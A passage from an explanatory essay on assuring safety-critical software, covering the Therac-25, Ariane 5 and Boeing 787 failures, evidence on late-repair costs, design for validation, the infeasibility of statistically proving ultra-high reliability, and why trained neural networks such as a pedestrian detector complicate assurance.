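# Building Quality into Safety-Critical Software from the Start, and Why Neural Networks Strain Its Assurance

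## Safety-critical software, assurance, and how a neural network differs from a written program

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. It runs flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiotherapy machines, railway signals and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. In many of these fields, a regulator allows such software into service only after its developers have shown how they specified, designed and checked it. Engineers developed the standards for this process for programs that people write line by line. Developers now also want to use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, mainly to recognise things in camera images.

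*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. The risk of flying on a commercial jet is very low. At the 2022 rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, a car with a dead emergency brake is in a hazardous state even on an empty road.

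### Faults, failures and spare parts

Hardware fails partly because it wears out. Two pumps of the same design seldom fail at the same time, so an engineer can make a system much safer by adding a second pump. Software does not wear out. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for medical device makers, traces the vast majority of software problems to mistakes in design and development. Software is easy to copy perfectly, so a mistake in the original is in every copy from the first day of service. Later versions can introduce more mistakes. The agency attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and in 192 of those, a change made after the first release had introduced the defect.

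A fault is a defect in the design or code. A failure is the wrong behaviour that appears when some input or condition triggers the fault. The Boeing 787, for example, had a fault in the units that control its generators. After 248 days of continuous power, a software counter in the unit overflowed, running past the largest number it could hold, and the unit went into a failsafe mode. (A counter of hundredths of a second would take 248.55 days to reach 2<sup>31</sup>, which suggests a 32-bit counter, though Boeing and the regulator did not publish its size.) After laboratory testing revealed the problem, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in an urgent directive in the Federal Register (2015) that if the four main units had started together, all four would shut down together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight.

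Every one of those units had the fault at delivery. The failure occurred only after 248 days without a restart, so as a stopgap the FAA required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which took about an hour. The defect stayed in the code until new software replaced it, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) made that replacement compulsory.

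Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until something activates it. They use "error" for a wrong internal state that comes between a fault and a failure, and many errors never affect the system's external behaviour. Their account also covers an apparent exception to the rule that software does not wear out. Some programs slow down or crash after running for a long time, for instance because they never release the memory they claim. Restarting such a program removes the symptom, but the underlying defect was introduced during development.

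Spare units protect poorly against a design fault, because the spare has the same fault. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and motion, one active and one on standby. Both ran the same software, and they stopped at almost the same time when it tried to convert a number that was too large for its new format. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the project had prepared for random hardware failures, which a backup can handle, but a design error shut down both units even though their hardware was working.

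### Verification, validation and evidence

A requirement is a statement of what a system or one of its parts must do, precise enough to check. Verification checks that the product meets its requirements, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in the real world. Ariane 5 illustrates the difference. The specification required the processor to stop whenever the software detected an exception, and the supplier complied. But the specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, although the software came from the older Ariane 4. The unit could therefore meet its specification and still be wrong for the rocket. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the problem, but nobody ran one.

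Assurance is the planned work that produces justified confidence that a system is safe enough, and the evidence from that work. An outside assessor, such as a regulator, needs this evidence even when the product works in a demonstration. A 787 with the fault still behaves normally on its 200th day of continuous power, and a demonstration covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. The developers know more than the assessor, but they are poorly placed to judge their own work. The FDA calls self-validation extremely difficult and recommends reviewers who had no part in the design.

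The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) treats software as "guilty until proven innocent", with the burden of proof on the developer. The Ariane board had come to the same view after finding that engineers assumed their software was correct until it was shown to be at fault. The Council's committee wanted more than a respected development process as proof. It wanted an explicit claim about the physical world (for example, that a radiotherapy machine delivers a certain dose), the assumptions about the surroundings that the claim depends on, and evidence that others can check. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

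Much of the assurance evidence for written software concerns the human-readable instructions that determine its behaviour. Traceability means recording links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that satisfy it. The required rigour depends on the software's assurance level, a grade based on how bad a failure would be. The most rigorous work includes test measures such as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

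### A neural network in one small computation

A neural network computes its output from numbers called weights. A toy version with two inputs, two intermediate units and one output has all the essential parts. Suppose the inputs are two measurements from a patch of a camera image, 0.8 and 0.5, and the output should be near 1 if the patch shows a pedestrian and near 0 if it does not. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. It then applies a function called ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. Let unit A have the weights 2 and −1, and unit B the weights −1 and 1:

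$$A = \max(0,\; 2\times 0.8 - 1\times 0.5) = 1.1$$

$$B = \max(0,\; -1\times 0.8 + 1\times 0.5) = \max(0,\,-0.3) = 0$$

The output is one more weighted sum, here with weights 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.5 × 1.1 + 1 × 0 = 0.55. Without the ReLU step, the two layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and so would a hundred layers. ReLU's bend at zero allows a large network to approximate complicated functions.

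In practice, training sets the weights, and nobody picks them by hand. Suppose the patch shows a pedestrian, so the right answer is 1. The squared error is then (1 − 0.55)², about 0.20. Training uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce this error, then moves the weight a small step that way. With a step size of 0.1, the output weight on A rises from 0.5 to 0.599, and A's own weights move to 2.036 and −0.9775. The weights into and out of B don't change, because B's output was zero. The same patch now produces 0.68, and the squared error has halved to 0.10.

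Real training repeats such steps over many examples, and a change that helps with one image may hurt with another. The National Academies note that a modern vision network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training rarely brings the error on the examples to zero, and even zero error would guarantee nothing about new images. Generalisation is how well a trained network performs on inputs outside its training examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs met in use and those used for training and testing, such as snow on the road when every training image was taken in summer.

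The program that runs all this is short and ordinary. In Python, with a standard numerical library, the toy network needs four lines:

```
def run(x, hidden, last):
    for W in hidden:
        x = np.maximum(0, W @ x)
    return last @ x
```

The expression `W @ x` does the multiplying and adding. A network of this type with a hundred layers would use the same four lines with bigger tables of weights. Real detectors add a few more kinds of ordinary arithmetic. A competent reviewer could check the code in minutes but would still not know whether the network recognises pedestrians.

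The code also contains no randomness. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes machine learning as fundamentally stochastic and classical software as essentially deterministic, but the randomness comes from training. Training commonly starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs yield different networks. The paper, written largely by people from aircraft, car and railway companies, covers only learning that ends before the system enters service. After that, the weights are fixed and the same input gives the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences on some parallel hardware.

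### A braking rule and a pedestrian detector

The simplest rule for an automatic brake is to brake when the distance to the obstacle is below *d*. Anyone can read this rule, and a reviewer can immediately object that a car at 70 km/h needs far more room than a car at 30, so no single *d* suits both. A better rule uses the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake, has a rule of this type. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, who describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), built it for a driving simulator and never for a real vehicle. When the radar finds an object less than 4 seconds from collision, assuming constant speed and direction, the software then checks what the object is.

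The 4 seconds can also be questioned by calculation, without a test run. At SMIRK's maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car travels about 78 metres in that time. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in about 27 metres, so the margin is generous. On ice, at 2 m/s², it needs about 94 metres, and the rule applies too late. Borg and colleagues avoid the harder conditions by limiting the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work, to clear daytime weather, a rural single-lane road, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

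The camera and YOLOv5, a trained detector with several million weights, determine whether the object is a pedestrian. Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so the detector's requirements are rates. It must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Errors in either direction are hazardous because the car may fail to brake for a person or may brake for a "ghost", and the driver has almost no chance to counteract the unneeded braking.

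A reviewer can learn little from reading the network's weights. The images used to develop the network showed three adult figures, while those used for its final verification showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. No line of code or single weight shows whether a network trained on the three adults will also detect a child, so somebody has to run the images through it and count the detections. Repairing a network also differs from repairing a written program. If an engineer finds that 4 seconds is too short in a program, they can change the number to 5 and work out the consequences. If a detector misses children, the engineer can add pictures of children and train it again, but this may shift any of the weights and so change how the network responds to adults.

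Determinism is less reassuring than it sounds, for a related reason. The braking rule has a known threshold of 4 seconds, but nobody has mapped the boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" across all possible images, each with 360,960 pixels in SMIRK's case. The National Academies reproduce a well-known example in which a change too small for the human eye to see made a network label a school bus an "ostrich", an error it would repeat every time it was given that same image.

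SMIRK therefore has a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks another component during operation and overrides it when it crosses a limit. The monitor rejects images that differ from the training data and applies some hand-written common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians cannot be in midair. The part that checks whether an image resembles the training data is itself a trained network.

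### "Non-traditional software"

*Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software* (Lennon and Ashmore, 2017) calls programs of this kind "non-traditional software". In traditional development, as the paper describes it, engineers refine a system's requirements step by step into source code, and they judge the completeness of their tests largely by how much of that code the tests have exercised. This assumes that the structure of the code governs what the program does. In a neural network it governs much less, and Lennon and Ashmore observe that the same generic software could be trained to perform two very different functions. The four lines above would serve equally well for a pedestrian detector and a monitor of engine vibration, and only the tables of weights would differ.

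Written software can also depend on data, so the boundary of "non-traditional" is not perfectly sharp. An engine controller, for example, reads tables of calibration values, and changing those values changes how the engine runs. But an engineer can usually state what an entry in a calibration table represents, such as the fuel to inject at a given speed and load, and can argue that it is too high. The weight of 2.036 in the toy network doesn't represent anything in particular, and a real detector has millions of weights like it.

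Lennon and Ashmore saw that requirements become harder to trace into such an implementation. Nearly a decade later, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still describes a mismatch between the iterative, data-driven development of machine learning and the document-centred, phase-by-phase process of aviation standards. Europe's aviation regulator uses its own term, learning assurance, for assurance work on the data, the training and the trained model.

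## Why quality has to be planned at the start and cannot be added at the end

"Learning assurance" is a recent term, but it rests on an idea older than software, that checking a finished product does not make it good. The FDA wants medical device makers to prevent defects and warns them against trying to "test quality into" code after writing it. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), a review of how to verify machine learning in cars, starts from the same premise, that engineers cannot add safety at the end of a design.

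The idea comes from manufacturing. Factories used to rely on inspectors at the end of the line to throw out bad parts. Statisticians such as W. Edwards Deming objected that inspection only sorts parts, and that a factory makes better ones by improving its process. Software is an extreme case because all copies of a program are identical, so an inspector can't separate good copies from bad ones.

Large software projects were in so much trouble by October 1968 that the NATO Science Committee sponsored a conference on the subject in Garmisch, Germany. *Software Engineering*, the conference report edited by Naur and Randell (1969), describes one remedy that participants discussed, which was to test during design instead of waiting until the end. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who attended, wanted programmers to avoid introducing bugs in the first place, because testing could show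 that a program had bugs but never that it had none. He is best known for opposing the "goto" statement, which lets a program jump from one place in its code to another. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) points out that his main motive was to keep programs simple enough to prove correct.

People who say that quality has to come first usually mean that early decisions about architecture and requirements determine which hazards anyone can control later, that faults cost more to repair the later they are found, that late repairs introduce new faults, and that nobody can honestly recreate some of the evidence afterwards. These claims need separate tests, and the one about cost is much weaker than its popularity suggests.

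### Early decisions and the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died as a result. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The machine could treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable rotated the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could reach the patient at a dangerous strength. Every machine that combines the two modes has this hazard, and manufacturers had traditionally controlled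 it with electromechanical interlocks, which keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place.

AECL's earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, had such interlocks because they were older stand-alone machines with a computer added for convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the outset. It chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection and used software to check the turntable. It also reused code from both earlier models. The commercial version was available in late 1982, and AECL's safety analysis followed in March 1983, after the main decisions had been built into the product. The analysis apparently left out software faults, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It did include the event "computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup>, but gave no justification for the number.

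In March 1986, an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. One part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, but another part did not and kept the beam settings for X-rays. The patient was prescribed 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received between 16,500 and 25,000. The same thing happened to another man at the hospital three weeks later, and both patients died.

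The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class arrived. After the Tyler accidents, the university's physicist found that the students were triggering the fault by editing the screen in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault had only been a nuisance.

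A common argument for reusing a component is that years of good service make it safer than new code, but that record is useful evidence only where the new surroundings match the old ones. The Therac-20's good record was partly due to its fuses, and Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. The Ariane 5 engineers similarly made the mistake of trusting code because it had worked on Ariane 4. Somebody has to show that the surroundings match, and the engineers who reuse a component often know the least about what used to protect it.

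Some early mistakes are in the requirements, and no test against those requirements will find them. The National Research Council describes a US soldier in Afghanistan who entered the coordinates for an air strike into a satellite-positioning receiver, noticed a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The designers had made the receiver reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change. The strike reportedly killed three soldiers. The Council's committee thought that a hazard analysis of the whole system should have revealed the danger, and that it would then have been easy to require the target to be a safe distance away. Leveson and Turner believe that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in requirements, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors.

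A hazard can be controlled later, and AECL eventually did so. Its final plan of July 1987 included a hardware circuit that cut the beam after a single bad pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. But the full set of changes took more than two years from the Tyler accidents, and the software itself remained hard to trust. AECL hired a consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. For two functions, beam scanning and energy selection, the consultant found no faulty path but could not give high confidence that there was none, because the code was complex, used many variables and had to be read in limited time. AECL therefore fitted interlocks that worked without the computer. Because of its early decisions, AECL could add protection around the software but could not show that the software was safe.

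### What a late repair costs

The FDA's guidance recommends a formal design review near the end of the requirements work, partly because problems are cheaper to fix at that point. Most software engineers would agree, and the usual evidence is a curve from Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). On that curve, the cost of fixing a fault in a large project rises about a hundredfold before the software is delivered.

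In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the data behind this belief. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related papers. The curve drew on large 1970s systems at IBM, the aerospace company TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs, and the individual data points are not public. A 2004 NASA report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples. Menzies and colleagues found some later measurements from real projects, of which some showed steep rises and others almost none. The raw data for these were also unavailable.

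They then tested the belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time by the minute and record the project phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. Two of the four researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that promotes the method. The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the total time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it found. This counts the hours spent reading in an early review as well as the minutes spent fixing defects, which makes the comparison with testing fairer.

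Median minutes per defect, from Menzies and colleagues:

| Phase that introduced the defect | Found in that phase's own review | Found in integration test | Found in system test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Defects found late tended to take longer to fix, but nowhere near a hundred times longer. The difference was statistically distinguishable from noise only for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes when found in a requirements review and 24 when found in unit testing. The slowest tenth of requirements defects took more than 42 minutes when found in a requirements review and more than 126 when found in system testing, also a threefold rise.

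This is good evidence against a universal law of rising costs, but weaker evidence about a flight-control system. The median project lasted 61 days, had six people and produced about 4,200 lines of code, and Boehm had already reported a much flatter curve for small projects. Menzies and colleagues tried to analyze similar projects separately, but their largest group had only 17. The data were also noisy enough to hide a moderate effect. The logs stop at delivery, so they omit recalls and grounded aircraft. The researchers reply that the older studies reported steep rises well before delivery, which should have shown up in these data. That is a fair argument against Boehm's curve, but the cost after delivery remains unmeasured.

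The teams had also done much of what the advocates of early quality recommend. They reviewed requirements, designs and code before testing, and removed 44% of the defects before coding began. Their late repairs may have taken little effort because their early work was good. Menzies and colleagues cite an older case that suggests the same. On a safety-critical missile-defence system with a million lines of code, the effort of repairs rose only slowly through coding and testing, and design changes took about twice the effort of other changes. Boehm attributed the slow rise to a process that had dealt with the architectural risks early.

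So there is no good evidence for any fixed multiple, including a promised hundredfold return on early reviews. A narrower argument is still plausible for safety-critical software. The FDA expects developers to re-establish that their software is valid after any change, even a small one, which includes working out what else the change could affect and testing those parts again. A ten-minute repair can therefore require weeks of checking. Menzies and colleagues did count the time to check each fix, but most of their projects were things like banking systems and consumer applications, which didn't have to give a safety regulator new evidence after a change.

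### Repairs that bring in new faults

Changes made after the first release account for 192 of the 242 software recalls (79%) in the FDA's data.

The 79% is the share of software recalls that came from changes, not the share of changes that went wrong. It depends partly on how many changes were made, since a device that receives ten updates has ten chances to pick up a defect after release and only one before it. The changes also included new features as well as repairs. Still, these products were working when they reached the market, and their manufacturers then introduced defects that led to recalls. At the least, many of the manufacturers were not checking their changes well enough.

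Menzies and colleagues offer more direct evidence, although they give no number for it. In their projects, fixes introduced new defects almost exclusively during testing and very rarely during inspections. They don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that correcting a design document disturbs little else, while a nearly finished program has many parts that already depend on each other. Johnson and Butler say that the interactions between subsystems in large systems are so subtle that it is extremely hard to work out which ones a change will affect.

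AECL made a late change to the Therac-25 because operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long. Before installing the first machine, it let operators copy existing values by pressing the return key, so they could complete the form with a quick series of key presses. This made it possible to edit a prescription within eight seconds.

AECL's later repairs show another danger, which is fixing the wrong thing. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected a faulty switch that reported the turntable's position, so they changed how the computer read the switches. AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", although it admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. That December, a machine with the new switch logic overdosed a patient in Yakima,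 Washington. The hospital's staff did not suspect the machine, partly because of AECL's claim.

After the Tyler accidents exposed the editing fault, AECL prepared a repair. In January 1987, before AECL had installed it, a different fault caused the Yakima machine to give another patient an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the program ran the same routine hundreds of times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero, an overflow like the one in the Boeing 787's generators. The operator happened to give the "set" command at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the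 Hamilton overdose too, and the FDA official who handled that case suspected this same one.

AECL fixed this fault with a trivial change. But its quality assurance manager also said that the hardware and software changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima accident. Some of those changes stopped an overdose regardless of its cause. Leveson and Turner take the main lesson of the case to be that complex software will always have another bug, so removing the known ones does not make a machine safe.

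Although changes are risky, a team can plan for quality early and still develop iteratively, building and revising the product in short cycles, provided that each change goes through the same analysis and checks as the original work. The FDA recommends no particular life-cycle model and accepts that developers may repeat tasks many times. Johnson and Butler call it unrealistic to freeze the requirements of a large project at the start, and most of the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied were probably iterative. A team that revises its hazard analysis in every cycle may do better than one that writes it only once. Retraining a neural network is a sweeping change and needs the same analysis and checks.

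### Evidence that someone has to record at the time

In July 1986 the FDA asked AECL for a documented test plan for the Therac-25's software. AECL replied that no single plan existed, because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they pressed him, he said he meant hours of use. One programmer had written the code over several years, apparently with very little documentation, and left the company in 1986. None of the AECL employees questioned in a later lawsuit could describe the programmer's education or experience.

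AECL could remedy some of this later. It wrote a test plan that November and completed a new safety analysis two years later. Anyone with the code can rerun a test or describe what the program does. But the reasons for a design, the alternatives developers rejected and the doubts they had are in people's heads, and are lost when those people leave or forget. A developer who reconstructs them later already knows how the product turned out, and has an interest in making every choice look deliberate. Leveson and Turner want engineers to record their reasons so that nobody accidentally undoes a safety decision in a later version. If the Therac-20 files had recorded what each interlock was meant to prevent, the designers of its successor would at least have known what protection they were removing.

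In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that no real project moves neatly from requirements to design to code, because customers do not know exactly what they want and designers discover important details only when they are well into the work. They still advised teams to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced, much as a mathematician publishes a clean proof and leaves out the false starts. Their advice is consistent with planning quality from the start, despite the subtitle, because they proposed faking only the order of events. They also wanted teams to record each alternative they had considered and why they had rejected it, which is hard to reconstruct later. An assessor can accept a document that was tidied up afterwards, but not a record of a review that never took place.

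Security certification gives some idea of what happens when the paperwork is done last. The National Research Council found in 2007 that a typical vendor seeking certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, hired a contractor to examine the finished product and any existing documents, then write the documents and tests the scheme required. A product could pass without the evaluators deeply understanding how it worked. The Council's committee called security certification a dismal failure and contrasted it with aviation, where many people credit the certification process and its surrounding culture for an excellent safety record. The comparison is suggestive at best, because security products face attackers and flight controls mostly do not, and the committee itself warned that there is little evidence on whether any certification scheme works.

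### Design for validation

If developers can gather some evidence only by planning for it, they have to think about evidence when they choose a design. Johnson and Butler, who worked on aircraft computers at NASA's Langley Research Center, called this "design for validation". Designers decide at the start how they will show that the system is safe enough, and they reject a faster or cheaper design if nobody could validate it.

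This puts four demands on a design. Engineers must be able to build a complete mathematical model of how the system could fail, and to measure every number in the model within a feasible time. They should prefer designs with fewer numbers to measure. The logic of the design must be simple enough to prove formally that it is correct. Finally, they must show by analysis that the model describes the system they built.

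Johnson and Butler illustrate the method with a computer that may fail with a probability of at most two in a million during a ten-hour mission. No single processor is that reliable, so the designers add a second one that takes over when the first fails. The takeover will not always work, because no dual system can detect every failure of its active processor. Let *C* be the fraction of failures from which the system recovers, λ the failure rate of each processor and *t* the length of the mission. The probability of losing the system is then approximately

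$$P \approx (\lambda t)^2 + 2\lambda t\,(1 - C)$$

The first term is the chance that both processors fail, and the second is the chance that one fails and the takeover does not work. Johnson and Butler's results imply a λ*t* of 0.001. With a perfect takeover, *P* is one in a million, which is within the limit. If the takeover works 99.9% of the time, *P* is three in a million, which exceeds the limit. To meet the limit, *C* must be at least 0.9995. Johnson and Butler estimate that measuring *C* well enough would take about 20,000 injected faults. At one fault a minute, the testing would take two weeks, which is feasible for a project.

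Their other example limits the probability of failure to one in a billion, a common requirement for the critical parts of an airliner. Five processors now vote on each output, and the engineers must show that the system survives more than 99.9998% of single failures. This would take over a million injected faults and nearly two years of non-stop testing. Johnson and Butler avoid the need for this measurement by having the designers arrange the system so that no single failure can bring it down, and then prove this mathematically. The proof is only possible if the designers have kept the design simple from the start.

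The designers of an experimental version of the F-16 fighter let the three channels of its flight-control computer run without a common clock, because they believed that synchronised channels would be more vulnerable to lightning and electromagnetic interference. The reason was sensible, but the design made the system much more complicated. Most of the anomalies in the flight tests came from design oversights made when engineers combined separately developed systems, and many of these came from unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the software that managed the redundancy.

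Design for validation also makes later changes less dangerous. After a modification, engineers can rerun the computer-checked proofs. The proofs for unaffected parts still hold, and those that fail show which parts need attention. However, the method may require extra hardware and people who can do formal logic. A proof is also only as good as the requirements and assumptions it starts from, as Johnson and Butler concede, so proving that Ariane 5's guidance software met its specification would not have saved the rocket.

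## How much testing a finished system would need

Johnson and Butler turned to mathematical proof because testing could not show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. The obstacle is arithmetic, and it applies to any software, whether written or trained, that engineers judge by running it and counting failures.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a program fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures per hour that never changes. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e<sup>−λt</sup>. An assessor wants to claim that λ is below some limit *r*. If the true rate were *r* or worse, the program would survive the test with a probability of at most e<sup>−rt</sup>, so the assessor makes the test long enough to bring this down to 5%:

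$$e^{-rt} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Claiming a failure rate below *r* per hour therefore takes about 3/*r* hours of testing without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4.6/*r* hours for 99%. If the program fails once during the test and nobody changes it, the 95% figure rises to about 4.7/*r*. The rule also works for systems that act only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. If such a system responds correctly to 30,000 realistic demands in a row, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

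The manufacturer of the Therac-25 cited 2,700 hours of use. Even without a single failure, that would have supported only a claim of less than one failure in 900 hours. Critical systems on airliners have to meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Under the rule, showing that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

That target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if it were met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

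Ricky Butler, co-author of *Design for Validation*, later worked through a target ten times stricter with his NASA colleague George Finelli. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, assumed a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> over a ten-hour mission, which is 10<sup>−10</sup> per hour. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure:

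| Units on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The 3/*r* rule would triple these times. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

Testers can sometimes run software faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and usually has little spare capacity, so one machine can't run the tests much faster than real time.

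But many machines can share the work, and computing has become far cheaper. A million processors simulating flights in real time would accumulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, accept that cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They expect doubts to centre instead on the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output was right. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the simulator would have to reproduce dangerous situations that are equally rare, and nobody has observed the real world for long enough to check that it does.

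### What the rule assumes

The rule requires test inputs that occur as often as they will in service, a program that nobody changes, and testers who notice every failure. It also requires that the chance of failure in the next hour not depend on how long the program has been running. The Boeing 787's generator controllers did not meet this last condition. If engineers had run 10,000 of them for 200 days each, they would have logged 48 million hours without a failure, enough to claim a failure rate below one in 16 million hours, but all 10,000 would have shut down on day 248 if left on.

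*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives examples of how the other conditions fail. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A customer may buy such software because it has a long record of running without failure for other users. If the customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will keep failing, even though all the other inputs match those in the record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning, but the program soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer.

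Ladkin was responding to an annex of IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics. The annex recommends statistical evaluation as particularly suitable for operating systems. The rule requires 30 million failure-free hours to support a claim of less than one failure in 10 million hours. But even if a company has logged 100 million such hours on an operating system, Ladkin sees no practical way to show that future inputs will resemble the logged ones. An operating system carries information over from one moment to the next, so a single "input" is everything that happens between switching on and switching off, and such a sequence almost never repeats exactly. The method suits simpler systems better, such as some nuclear protection systems that return to the same starting state after each use.

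Unnoticed failures also make a system's record look better than its actual performance. A log of the Therac-25's failures would have omitted the first Yakima overdose, because the hospital's staff did not suspect the machine.

Engineers in other fields need fewer tests because they can use the result of one test to predict others. If a bridge holds 40 tonnes, it will hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning doesn't work for software, because its output can jump between two neighbouring inputs and its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much load, as a bridge's do. For example, the 787's counter worked up to its maximum value and failed on the next tick.

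Testers also can't assume that a neural network detector will be right about an image because it was right about two similar ones. The toy network's output never jumps as its inputs change, but a detector converts its score into a yes or no at some threshold. In a large network, the score can change very steeply, as when a network labeled a slightly altered picture of a school bus an "ostrich".

### Extrapolating from the bugs already found

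Developers usually fix the faults they find in testing, and the program fails less and less often. A "reliability growth model" fits a curve to this improvement and predicts the failure rate after the latest fix. If the curve is regular enough, perhaps a team could project it down to one in a billion without running the whole test.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One, A1, failed on 98% of inputs with its first bug, on 11% with its second and on 0.08% with its sixth. On the fitted curve, each bug caused failures about a quarter as often as the one before. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> for the mission allows about 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input. The curve falls below that level once 23 bugs are gone.

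But the team has to find the 23 bugs first, and each takes about four times as long to appear as the one before. The last would appear about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, an average wait of 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures are based on the generous assumption that a curve fitted to a handful of bugs holds across another eleven orders of magnitude. Extrapolation helps so little because the last bug that matters is only slightly more frequent than the failure rate the team wants to show.

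Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. They estimated its mean time to the next failure at intervals during debugging (times are in units of running time):

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
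| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

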